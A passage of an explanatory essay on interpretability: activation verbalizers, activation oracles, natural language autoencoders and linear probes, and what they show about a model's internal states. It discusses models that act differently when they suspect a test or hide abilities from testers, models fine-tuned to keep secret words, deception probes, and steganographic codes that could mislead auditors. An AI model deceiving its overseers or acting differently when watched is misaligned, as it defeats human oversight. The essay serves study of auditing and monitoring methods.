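# Verbal and geometric evidence about what a neural network represents

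## What does it mean to say that a network represents something?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts, and on other numbers that it computes each time it reads a prompt. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain those computations in terms a person can follow. Many interpretability researchers study what patterns in the computed numbers stand for. A pattern might stand for the city of Paris, the truth of a statement, or the fact that the current conversation is a safety test with no real customer.

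Researchers now have two kinds of evidence about what a network represents. They can train one language model to describe another's internal numbers in English, and they can measure those numbers directly, looking for directions and distances that match something in the world. Both kinds already inform decisions about released products. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's auditors read machine-written sentences about Claude Opus 4.6's internal states before its release and checked what they found by other methods. How much we can conclude from either kind of evidence depends on what "represents" means, and researchers use the word for several claims, some much stronger than others.

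### Tokens, layers and activations

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of processing steps called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's list separately (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). If the prompt is "New Orleans is in", the list for "in" ends up containing enough information from the earlier words for a good model to give "Louisiana" a high probability as the next word.

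Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The stream's contents at one layer and one token form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, which researchers call an activation. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) estimates that each vector in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has over 10,000 numbers. Anthropic keeps the exact dimensions private. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers yields 60,000 such vectors. The model that produces them is called the target model.

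An activation with 10,000 entries is a point in a space of 10,000 dimensions. A direction in that space gives each entry a weight. For an activation *h* and a direction *w* of length 1, the weighted sum *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … is the distance that *h* extends along *w*. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this in two dimensions, as does the following example with invented numbers. The true statements "Paris is in France" and "Madrid is in Spain" produce the activations (5, 0) and (0, 5), and the false statement "Paris is in Spain" produces (1, 1). Neither entry alone separates true from false, because the false statement's value falls between those of the two true ones. Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), however, the true statements score 3.0 and 4.0 and the false one scores 1.4, so in this example the direction tracks truth. An experimenter could also move the false statement's activation two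 units along that direction, to a score of 3.4, and test whether the model began to treat the statement as true.

### Four sources of evidence

Decoded sentences come from a verbalizer, a language model that takes an activation as input and writes text about it. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers questions about the activation. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) combines a verbalizer with a reconstructor, which turns the text back into an activation. The NLA is trained to produce text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the original activation.

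A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's values, as in the toy example. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on many activations whose labels they know.

Sparse dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with about 100 active at a time. Chalmers discusses the most famous one, which responds above all to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it.

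In an intervention, an experimenter changes an activation to see how the output changes. They may add a direction (steering), remove one (ablation) or copy in an activation from another run of the model (patching).

Decoded sentences count as verbal evidence because they are made of words, which may be true or false, while probes and features count as geometric evidence because they yield positions along directions. The two kinds overlap slightly, since a person or a model also gives each feature a short written label, which is a guess about the geometry. Interventions can test both kinds, because a sentence and a direction each imply something about what the model would do if the activation were different. In an experiment that Chalmers retells, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probing to find how its activations encoded a black tile on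 the square e4. When they altered the activation to encode a white tile there, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a sentence in a similar way. Their NLA's text suggested that Claude Opus 4.6, at the end of the first line of a couplet, was planning to rhyme on "rabbit". They rewrote the text to be about a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added the difference strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and mostly ended its line on "mouse" or "house", though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

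### Presence, use and content

Engineers often call any internal activation a representation, whatever it does. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object to this habit only when someone draws conclusions from it that require a stronger sense of the word. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the stronger sense, in which a representation helps explain why a system succeeds or fails at its task. A claim about a network's internal state can therefore be about presence (someone can read the information from the activation), use (the model relies on it) or content (the state is about one thing rather than something that merely correlates with it).

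Harding makes presence precise with information theory. Let Z be the property of interest, for instance whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. The information that an activation *h* carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly its predictions miss, cannot fall below H(Z | h). Subtracting the loss from H(Z) thus gives a minimum for the information present. If half the transcripts are tests, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits on transcripts outside its training set indicates that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the matter. A probe that fails proves little, since a better one might succeed.

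Carrying information in this sense is common. Smoke carries information about fire, and thermometers carry information about temperature, to use two stock examples from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). A network that has processed a prompt will carry information about many properties of the prompt that play no part in its answer.

To establish that a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes removing only that information. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain without changing the readings of probes for other properties. The output must then get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model is choosing a verb to follow "the man with the children", and the experimenter erases whether the subject is singular or plural. If the model previously gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, an even split would be good evidence that it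 relied on the erased information. A switch to 99% "was" would not, because the model would still be marking the subject as singular and the intervention would have damaged something else.

Recent experiments suggest that a network may make little use of much of the information a probe can find in it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model that they had instructed to answer factual questions deceptively, and broke the probe's direction down into SAE features. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing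 random features flipped 1%. The 6% figure is more telling than the higher figures for the overlapping features, which are partly due to selection because the experimenters had picked those features for their influence on the answer. When they chose features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other, the gap shrank to 12% against 8.5%.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested six Pythia models at eight stages of training each. Probes could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage (a score of at least 0.990, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the activation along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing it along random directions. Xun tested only one kind of push at one layer and does not infer that steering is impossible. The models may well have relied on the variable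 through some other direction. But the result undermines the inference that a model reads a variable wherever a probe can.

It is harder to establish what a state represents than whether the model uses it. A state may influence the output and still represent something other than what its label suggests. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) describes a probe that seems to read a model's eventual answer partway through its written reasoning, but may instead be tracking what comes next in the text, which can differ from what the model will conclude. Harding's requirement that other properties stay fixed offers some protection against such alternatives, but only those the experimenter has thought to probe for.

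### Being wrong about something

Long before language models existed, philosophers studied what gives a mental state its content by asking how such a state can be wrong. Smoke in a forest means fire in the sense that where there is smoke, there is a fire. This natural meaning cannot be false, whereas a thought that a friend has measles can be. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, nothing can carry the information that *p* unless *p* is true, so a mind that only carried information could never make a mistake. Yet the capacity to misrepresent is widely held to be essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. If a fox in poor light sets off someone's "dog" state, a theory of content has to explain why the state wrongly represents the fox as a dog rather than correctly representing it as a dog-or-fox.

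One family of answers appeals to function. In the teleosemantic theories of Ruth Millikan and Dretske, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that function comes from evolution or, in some versions, learning. Nicholas Shea holds that representations stand in relations to the world that a system can exploit to perform a task, and that learning can determine what the task is. His account suits neural networks, which are trained but did not evolve. None of these answers has won general agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, so auditors have no settled test for what a state represents.

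Harding proposes an experimental test for misrepresentation. Suppose a model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and an experimenter suspects that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. The experimenter shifts the activation until probes classify the word as a noun, keeping other properties fixed. If the model now tends to accept the sentence, the original state misrepresented the word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves misrepresentation out of its criteria because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, which limits how far any finding generalises. This second objection matters to anyone who tests a model on one set of tasks and then releases it to do others. The experiment is still useful to someone who doesn't make misrepresentation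 a criterion, because it shows that the model follows its internal state even when that state is wrong.

Belief asks for more again. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on matters where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they respect logic and survive rephrasing, so that a high score for a statement goes with a low score for its negation.
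- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the state works across subjects, from geography to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model draws on the state, in the role of a belief, when it settles on its output.

High accuracy alone does not show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth on any practical set of examples, such as being "true and easy to verify online". In earlier work, the same two philosophers re-examined a probe that had appeared to detect truth in a model. Its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

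### "The model believes it is being tested"

Suppose a model declines to help with a simulated fraud, and a verbalizer reading its activations produces this sentence. Researchers use the term "unverbalized evaluation awareness" for cases where the activations show signs that a model thinks it is being tested, although it does not say so.

As a claim of presence, the sentence requires only that activations differ between tests and real use in a way that a reader can detect in new transcripts. Almost any competent model will meet this requirement, because test prompts tend to be worded differently from real ones, and the activations of a model that processes wording will reflect the difference.

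If the claim is that the model uses the state, then weakening the state while holding other things fixed must change what the model does about the fraud. The direction of that change is hard to predict. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, but have opposite effects on what they say. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual to make a good impression, or might hide an ability that would alarm its testers. An experimenter who hasn't said beforehand which to expect can interpret almost any change as confirmation.

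To show what a state represents, an experimenter must rule out other interpretations that fit the same evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Šekrst and Geld observe that a state which tracked the artificiality of a prompt, or the formatting typical of benchmarks, would respond to the usual checks exactly as a belief about testing would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues grant that a model's underlying beliefs are unobservable. The most informative cases are those where the interpretations predict different results, such as a real customer who writes like a benchmark, or an examiner who writes like a customer but accidentally reveals that the company in the story does not exist. Harding's approach to error suggests a further check. If the state activates by mistake in a real conversation and the model starts to act as it does in tests, switching the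 state off should restore its usual behavior.

A state that is plainly about testing might still not be a belief. Chalmers separates concepts from propositions, and propositions from attitudes. The concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans", and a system may suppose a proposition, or aim at it, without believing it. Similarly, the concept of a test will be active when a user pastes in an article about AI evaluation, and also when the model considers the idea that it is in a test and rejects it. The model thinks it is being tested only if the state concerns the current conversation and the model treats the proposition as true. We can postpone the question of whether to call this a belief. Chalmers proposes the term "generalised attitudes" for states that a system could have without having a mind, much as a thermostat represents one temperature and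 aims at another.

### Faithfulness and the needs of safety

A description is faithful to the degree that it is true of the state it describes and of that state's role in producing the output. Šekrst and Geld emphasize the role and recommend checking it by intervention. The sentence "The prompt reads like a benchmark, so the model is being careful" may describe the state correctly but misstate its role, if the carefulness had another cause. Decoded sentences are more prone to this error than probe readings. A probe outputs a number, and the investigator decides how strong a claim to base on it. When a verbalizer uses verbs such as "believes", "plans" and "decides", its output already makes claims about the state's content and how the model uses it.

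Some safety work requires only presence. A monitor that flags suspicious transcripts for human review needs a signal that correlates with trouble in the transcripts it will process, whether or not the model relies on that signal. Most claims in an audit require more. An auditor who discounts a model's good behaviour because "it believed it was being tested" is making a claim of use, that the behaviour depended on the state. To predict that the model will behave worse with real customers, the auditor also needs to know the state's content. If the state tracks stilted prose, customers who write stiffly will still get the careful behaviour, and those who write naturally are at risk. If it tracks testing itself, every real customer is at risk, and polishing the test prompts will expose the problem only if it removes the cues by which the model recognises the test.

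## How are activations turned into sentences?

A language model normally takes text as input, so a researcher who wants one to describe an activation needs a way to insert it. Activations have the same length as the vectors that represent input tokens, so the researcher can write a prompt with a placeholder token, run the model, and overwrite the placeholder's vector with an activation from somewhere else. The model then processes the activation as if it were part of the prompt. Since 2024, researchers have built a series of methods on this technique. The later methods train the describing model, which the early ones left unchanged.

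### Using an untrained model

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) studied how a model interprets a name. They ran the model on the name and copied the activation at its last token, at some layer. They then gave the model a second prompt that listed three other names, each followed by a short description, and ended in a placeholder, "x". When they replaced the activation at "x" with the copied one, the model continued the pattern and wrote a description.

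They tried this with "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. Activations from the first two layers produced a description of Wales, the country. The fourth layer gave a title held by queens, the fifth gave the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and the sixth gave Diana herself. The last token is only "Wales", so this sequence suggests that the model combines it with information from the earlier words over several layers. A probe would be unlikely to reveal this, because the experimenter has to choose its possible answers in advance.

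Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared the method with probes on twelve sets of facts, such as countries' currencies and the colours of fruit. The method did clearly better on six sets and clearly worse on one. When the task was to name companies' chief executives, it averaged 48% accuracy, against 5% for the probe. However, the comparison favoured the method, because an answer counted as correct if it appeared in the text after an insertion at any of the model's layers. This gave the method many attempts at each question, while the probe had one. On half of the sets, the probe also had fewer than 40 examples for training and testing combined.

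The result for chief executives also shows why a correct description can mislead. If the activation for "Microsoft" is inserted into a prompt that asks for the company's chief executive, the model may then retrieve the executive's name from its weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can add information the activation did not hold. They can guarantee only that nothing further enters from the original prompt.

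Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, found a way to estimate how much of a description comes from the activation. Their prompt consists of placeholders followed by a request to repeat or summarise the "message". Suppose the output is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have contained all of that, or only Mount Everest, with the model supplying a likely continuation. For each word *t* they compute

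score(*t*) = P(*t* | earlier words, activation inserted) − P(*t* | earlier words, no activation inserted).

A word that the model would have written anyway scores near zero. But the score cannot detect everything the model adds, because a fact that the model retrieves from its weights in response to the activation also scores highly.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-70B-Chat with short stories set in simple game worlds. Given the activation at an object's last mention, the model had to choose which of two states the object was in at the end of the story. It was right 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well.

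### Training on questions and answers

An activation from the middle of a model is quite different from the token vectors that the first layer normally receives. In *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in December 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt attribute the unreliability of the untrained methods to this mismatch. They address it by training the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target model.

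Training the verbalizer requires examples with correct answers, but nobody can look at an activation's 4,000 numbers and write down what they mean. Pan and colleagues therefore control what the activation should contain. They give the target model an instruction followed by an ordinary question, such as "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, then writes questions and answers about the instruction's effect. For example, the question might be how the assistant will speak, and the answer "Like a pirate". The verbalizer receives the target model's activations and the question, and training makes the correct answer more probable. The full dataset has 16,732 examples.

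The verbalizer could simply read the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues often supply only the activations from the ordinary question. These still contain traces of the instruction, because attention carries information forward from it.

The trained verbalizer was tested on conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model to play a famous person. When choosing among 25 scientists, it identified the person 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4, although GPT-4 read the whole visible conversation and the verbalizer received only activations from the user's part. It beat SelfIE by 77.3 points, which is strong evidence that training matters. In one conversation, the model was playing Claude Shannon and hinted at being a codebreaker. The visible text fitted Alan Turing equally well, but the verbalizer could tell the two apart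 from the activations.

The weakness of this approach is that the answers describe an instruction, and training treats them as true of the activation whether or not the target model followed the instruction. Pan and colleagues noticed that models did not always comply, so they worded some instructions more emphatically and had a more capable model write other conversations. A larger problem for safety work is that researchers can write correct answers only for things they have arranged themselves or can check in the text. For a model's unspoken suspicion that a conversation is a test, they have to hope that what the verbalizer learned from examples about pirates and scientists carries over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists this kind of generalisation among the method's open problems.

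### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tried to improve generalisation by making the training data larger and more varied. They used about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 came from the dataset of Pan and colleagues.
- 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it is positive in tone or whether a statement is true.
- 600,000 asked the oracle to predict the words just before or just after the place from which the activations came.

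Word prediction needs no human or machine to write the answers, so any collection of text can supply more training examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 400,000 examples, 60% of them word prediction. It did better on most tests than an oracle trained on the same number of examples made up only of questions. Increasing the total to a million examples improved the results further.

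They also changed how the activation enters the model. If *v* is the activation under study and *h* is the placeholder's own activation after the second layer, the oracle continues from

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The formula keeps the direction of *v* but gives it the length of *h*, so vectors from different layers arrive at the same strength. An auditor can even insert the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of data) and ask what has changed. When Karvonen and colleagues simply overwrote *h* at this layer, the activations grew 100,000-fold in length during training.

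The best-known test of the oracles is based on the party game Taboo. Other researchers had fine-tuned twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, each to give hints about one secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues told each copy to reveal its word, and each gave a harmless reply. They then passed the activations from this prompt to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

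This test is demanding because the secret word appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's fine-tuning data, and the oracle's training used activations only from the original Gemma. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the oracle's accuracy, since always giving the same one of the twenty words would score 5%. But the oracle was wrong almost four times in five, and it gave its wrong answers without warning because it had not been trained to express uncertainty.

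The score also depends on choices that an auditor would find hard to make. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported results for the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. The choice of activations mattered more. An oracle trained only on Pan and colleagues' data scored 4.4% on Taboo when given activations from the whole prompt, and 21.6% when given only the activation at the token where the assistant's reply begins. On most other tests, using the whole prompt worked better. An auditor who does not already know the secret has no way to find out which choice is right in a given case.

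Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on three other auditing tasks. In one, a model followed a secret instruction given to it in coded form. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method, but clever prompting of the model did better than both. The oracle was best or tied for best on the other two tasks, which concerned a user's gender and the subject of a model's fine-tuning.

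### Natural language autoencoders

Everything so far depends on someone knowing the correct answer in advance. The NLA needs no such answers, because its reconstructor can test a description of any activation. In the version of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a single pass works as follows:

1. The target model processes some ordinary text, and the researchers take one activation from a middle or late layer and rescale it to length 1. For the main Claude NLAs, the layer was two-thirds of the way through the model.
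2. The verbalizer, a copy of the target model, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the vector of a placeholder token.
3. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, sampling one token at a time.
4. The reconstructor, a copy of the target model cut off at the layer from which the activation came, processes the description inside a second fixed prompt.
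5. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) turns the reconstructor's activation at its last token into an estimate, *ĥ*, of the original activation *h*.

Šekrst and Geld explain that the map is necessary because the reconstructor's activation reflects the prompt it has processed, which contains a description.

Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original and the estimate,

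L = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

where E stands for the average over many activations and over the descriptions sampled for each. The two halves of the NLA learn in different ways. For the reconstructor this is ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as the values to predict. The verbalizer affects the loss only through the words it samples, and a choice between words is all or nothing, so the usual method of tracing an error back through the network breaks down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead, with −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as the reward. For their open-model NLAs, they sample several descriptions of the same activation and make the better ones more likely. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training favours the first two, which beat the average of 0.25. Both halves then update, and the next batch begins.

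Nothing in this reward requires the description to be true, or even to be English. The NLA's text is readable for two other reasons.

An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token, because it was never trained to take one as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a supervised warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points, take the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The wording of the summary prompt also affects the results. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. In early experiments without this stage, some runs ended in garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The warm start also affects the style of the finished NLAs, which still write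 in the short paragraphs with bold headings that Claude used.

The other is a penalty on the reward based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A verbalizer loses reward if its word choices stray too far from those of a reference model, so an odd string raises the total reward only if it helps the reconstructor enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty slows the decline in writing quality, but quality still fell steadily during training.

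Chalnev independently developed a similar method at about the same time as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, and called it Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles. It also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and combines a supervised warm start with reinforcement learning under the same kind of penalty. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023 under the name Consistency Lens.

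### Measuring reconstruction

The raw loss means little without knowing how much activations vary to begin with. The fraction of variance explained compares the loss with the error from always guessing the mean activation, *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖².

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The reconstructor estimates the first as (0.8, 0.3) and the second as (0.4, 0.9). The squared errors are 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 and 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17, which average 0.15. The FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

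A score of 0.7 can seem closer to perfect than it is, because FVE uses squared distances. The remaining error is 30% of the original when squared, but about 55% (√0.3) as a distance. The score also depends on the guess used for comparison. Against a constant guess of (0, 0), which has a squared error of 1, the same estimates would score 0.85. According to the notes to *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a small public NLA, another common baseline would raise its score by about 10 percentage points.

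The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reach 0.6 to 0.8. The score rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the last. The outside developer ceselder obtained similar results on a Chinese open model in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, where FVE rose from 0.53 to about 0.78 over 800 steps of reinforcement learning.

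Training an NLA takes a lot of computation. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors, or about 580 processor-hours, to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model more than twice that size in 90 hours on the somewhat newer H200. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens, about the longest that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical to cover in full, would require five million tokens of description. Auditors therefore have to choose which parts of a longer transcript to examine, and they may miss the place where the relevant state appears. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, runs two NLAs trained by Anthropic, for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, so people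 can try the method without training anything.

### Does better reconstruction mean more informative text?

Training rewards only reconstruction, so it might have raised the FVE without making the descriptions more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with five evaluations, each testing whether a known fact that the activation could be expected to contain was recoverable from the description. Scores on all five rose with FVE during training, for NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. The Opus 4.6 NLA improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification task, so most of its accuracy came from the warm start.

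FVE is less useful for comparing different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout, yet it did best on four of the five evaluations. Opus may have more information in its activations, which would make them harder to rebuild and their descriptions more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all the evaluations. The evaluations therefore show that descriptions become more informative, but not that they contain information a reader of the prompt would lack.

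### Could the description be a code?

Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code that carries information in word order or odd phrasing, which a human reader would not notice. Researchers call this steganography. The plain meaning of the text an auditor reads would then have little to do with the activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points, and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, whereas it should have fallen sharply if the information lay in the exact words or their order. The drop did not grow as training went on.

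Two other changes to the description made the reconstruction substantially worse. One rewrote the description to make it coherent, which meant removing contradictory claims, and the other cut it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not count this as clear evidence of a code, since both changes remove content as well as altering wording. That is fair, but the result for the coherent version should still worry an auditor, because it implies that the reconstructor uses claims that cannot all be true and that a sensible reader would discard.

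Paraphrase and translation preserve meaning, so these tests can only expose codes that depend on something other than meaning. If a verbalizer mentioned medieval Korea whenever an activation had some unrelated property, the French version would mention medieval Korea too, and the reconstructor would do just as well. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, an outside analysis of the NLA for Gemma 3 12B, found that replacing a paragraph with one from a randomly chosen description hurt reconstruction more than deleting it. The reconstructor evidently responds to what the paragraphs are about, but it would also do so if the topics were a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would produce steganography, though they have not seen it in their own runs with the warm start.

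### Questions give cues

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an NLA's descriptions are stronger evidence than an oracle's answers because no question prompts them. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The auditors probably wouldn't have thought to ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. If they had, the question would have suggested an answer, and a "yes" might have been just a plausible guess.

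Suppose, using invented numbers, that an oracle asked whether an activation represents the user as Russian answers "yes" for 90% of the activations that do and 30% of those that don't. A "yes" then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 3, and a "no" cuts them to a seventh. Suppose also that NLA descriptions mention Russian for 40% of the activations in the first group and 1% in the second. A mention then multiplies the odds by 40, but if the description doesn't mention Russian, the odds fall only to about 60% of what they were. An unprompted description is therefore better for finding something nobody suspected, while a direct question may be better for ruling out an existing suspicion.

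The advantage depends on how rarely the verbalizer mentions irrelevant subjects. In the five language-switching transcripts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined, mentions of languages other than the relevant one stayed near zero, so a mention of Russian was informative. A mention of a subject that appears in half of the verbalizer's descriptions would be much less informative to an auditor.

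An oracle's answers also depend on how a question is worded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made oracles by training some of their verbalizers further on Pan and colleagues' data, and found that simple rewordings moved scores by as much as 10% in either direction. One of their examples compares "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question suggests a motive that the oracle can simply confirm. This further training used a single narrow dataset, and better training might make the answers more consistent. For now, an auditor who tries several wordings and reports only the most striking answer will overstate the evidence, so it makes sense to choose the wordings beforehand and report all the answers.

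A question can shape the answer in ways that rewording it does not reveal. In a post about activation oracles, Anthropic describes a model whose activations represent several facts about a user, but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict nationality might infer this from those facts and answer "Irish" however the question is phrased. That answer would be correct about the user but would wrongly suggest that the model had reached the same conclusion. An NLA could make the same inference, but its prompt doesn't direct it towards the user's nationality.

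Recent work tries to combine the two approaches. The method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) first writes out what it can recover from the activation without seeing any question, then evaluates that text in a separate step. The question therefore cannot influence what the first step reads from the activation, and an auditor can inspect the text to see what an answer is based on. The reader model does not have to be a copy of the target model. A reader built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, did better on the activations of larger models than verbalizers matched to those models.

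## What does a linear probe show?

A linear probe returns one number for each activation, and the researcher who trains it chooses beforehand what that number is meant to indicate. Unlike a verbal explanation, the number leaves no room for embellishment. The arithmetic is easy to do by hand, and most mistakes come from what people conclude when the probe is accurate.

### The arithmetic

A probe takes the weighted sum of an activation *h* and adds a constant *b*:

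*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*.

The logistic function then turns *z* into a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Logistic regression adjusts the weights and the constant until these probabilities fit a set of labelled examples as closely as possible. A cruder method, which involves no fitting, is to average the activations in each class and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the probe's direction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes probes of this kind, made from activations in testing contexts and in deployment contexts.

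Suppose activations had only three entries and averaged (2, 1, 3) over transcripts of tests and (0, 2, 1) over transcripts of real use. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the weights (2, −1, 2). With these weights, the test average scores 4 − 1 + 6 = 9 and the real-use average scores 0, so a sensible dividing line is the midpoint, 4.5, which makes *b* −4.5. A new transcript with the activation (2, 1, 1) gets *z* = 4 − 1 + 2 − 4.5 = 0.5, which puts it just on the test side. The logistic function turns 0.5 into 62%, but this is unlikely to be a reliable probability unless the scale of the weights was fitted to data, as in logistic regression.

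### Scores and controls

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three tests score 9, 5 and 2, and two real conversations score 4 and 1, the test scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC near 0 means that the probe ranks almost everything backwards.

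A monitor needs a threshold score above which to flag a response, and AUROC doesn't specify one. A common choice is the score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed. How this threshold is calculated can greatly change the measured detection rate. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-examined the Apollo probe, a widely used deception probe whose makers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate. The released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe scored whole responses by averaging over their tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate fell to 73.2%.

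A probe must be scored on examples that were not used to train it. Activations have thousands of entries, so some direction will almost always separate a few hundred examples perfectly, even if the labels are arbitrary. The scoring examples must also be separate from those used to choose among probes. The 2025 work on evaluation awareness trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six datasets and 80 layers, and picked the best for each dataset by its AUROC on a separate test. Some of 480 probes will do well on any one test by luck, so the six selected probes needed validation on other data.

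Even on new examples, a flexible probe may be doing the work itself. A probe for parts of speech could memorise which words are usually nouns, and the activation would then need to supply only the identity of the word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. They then calculated

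selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

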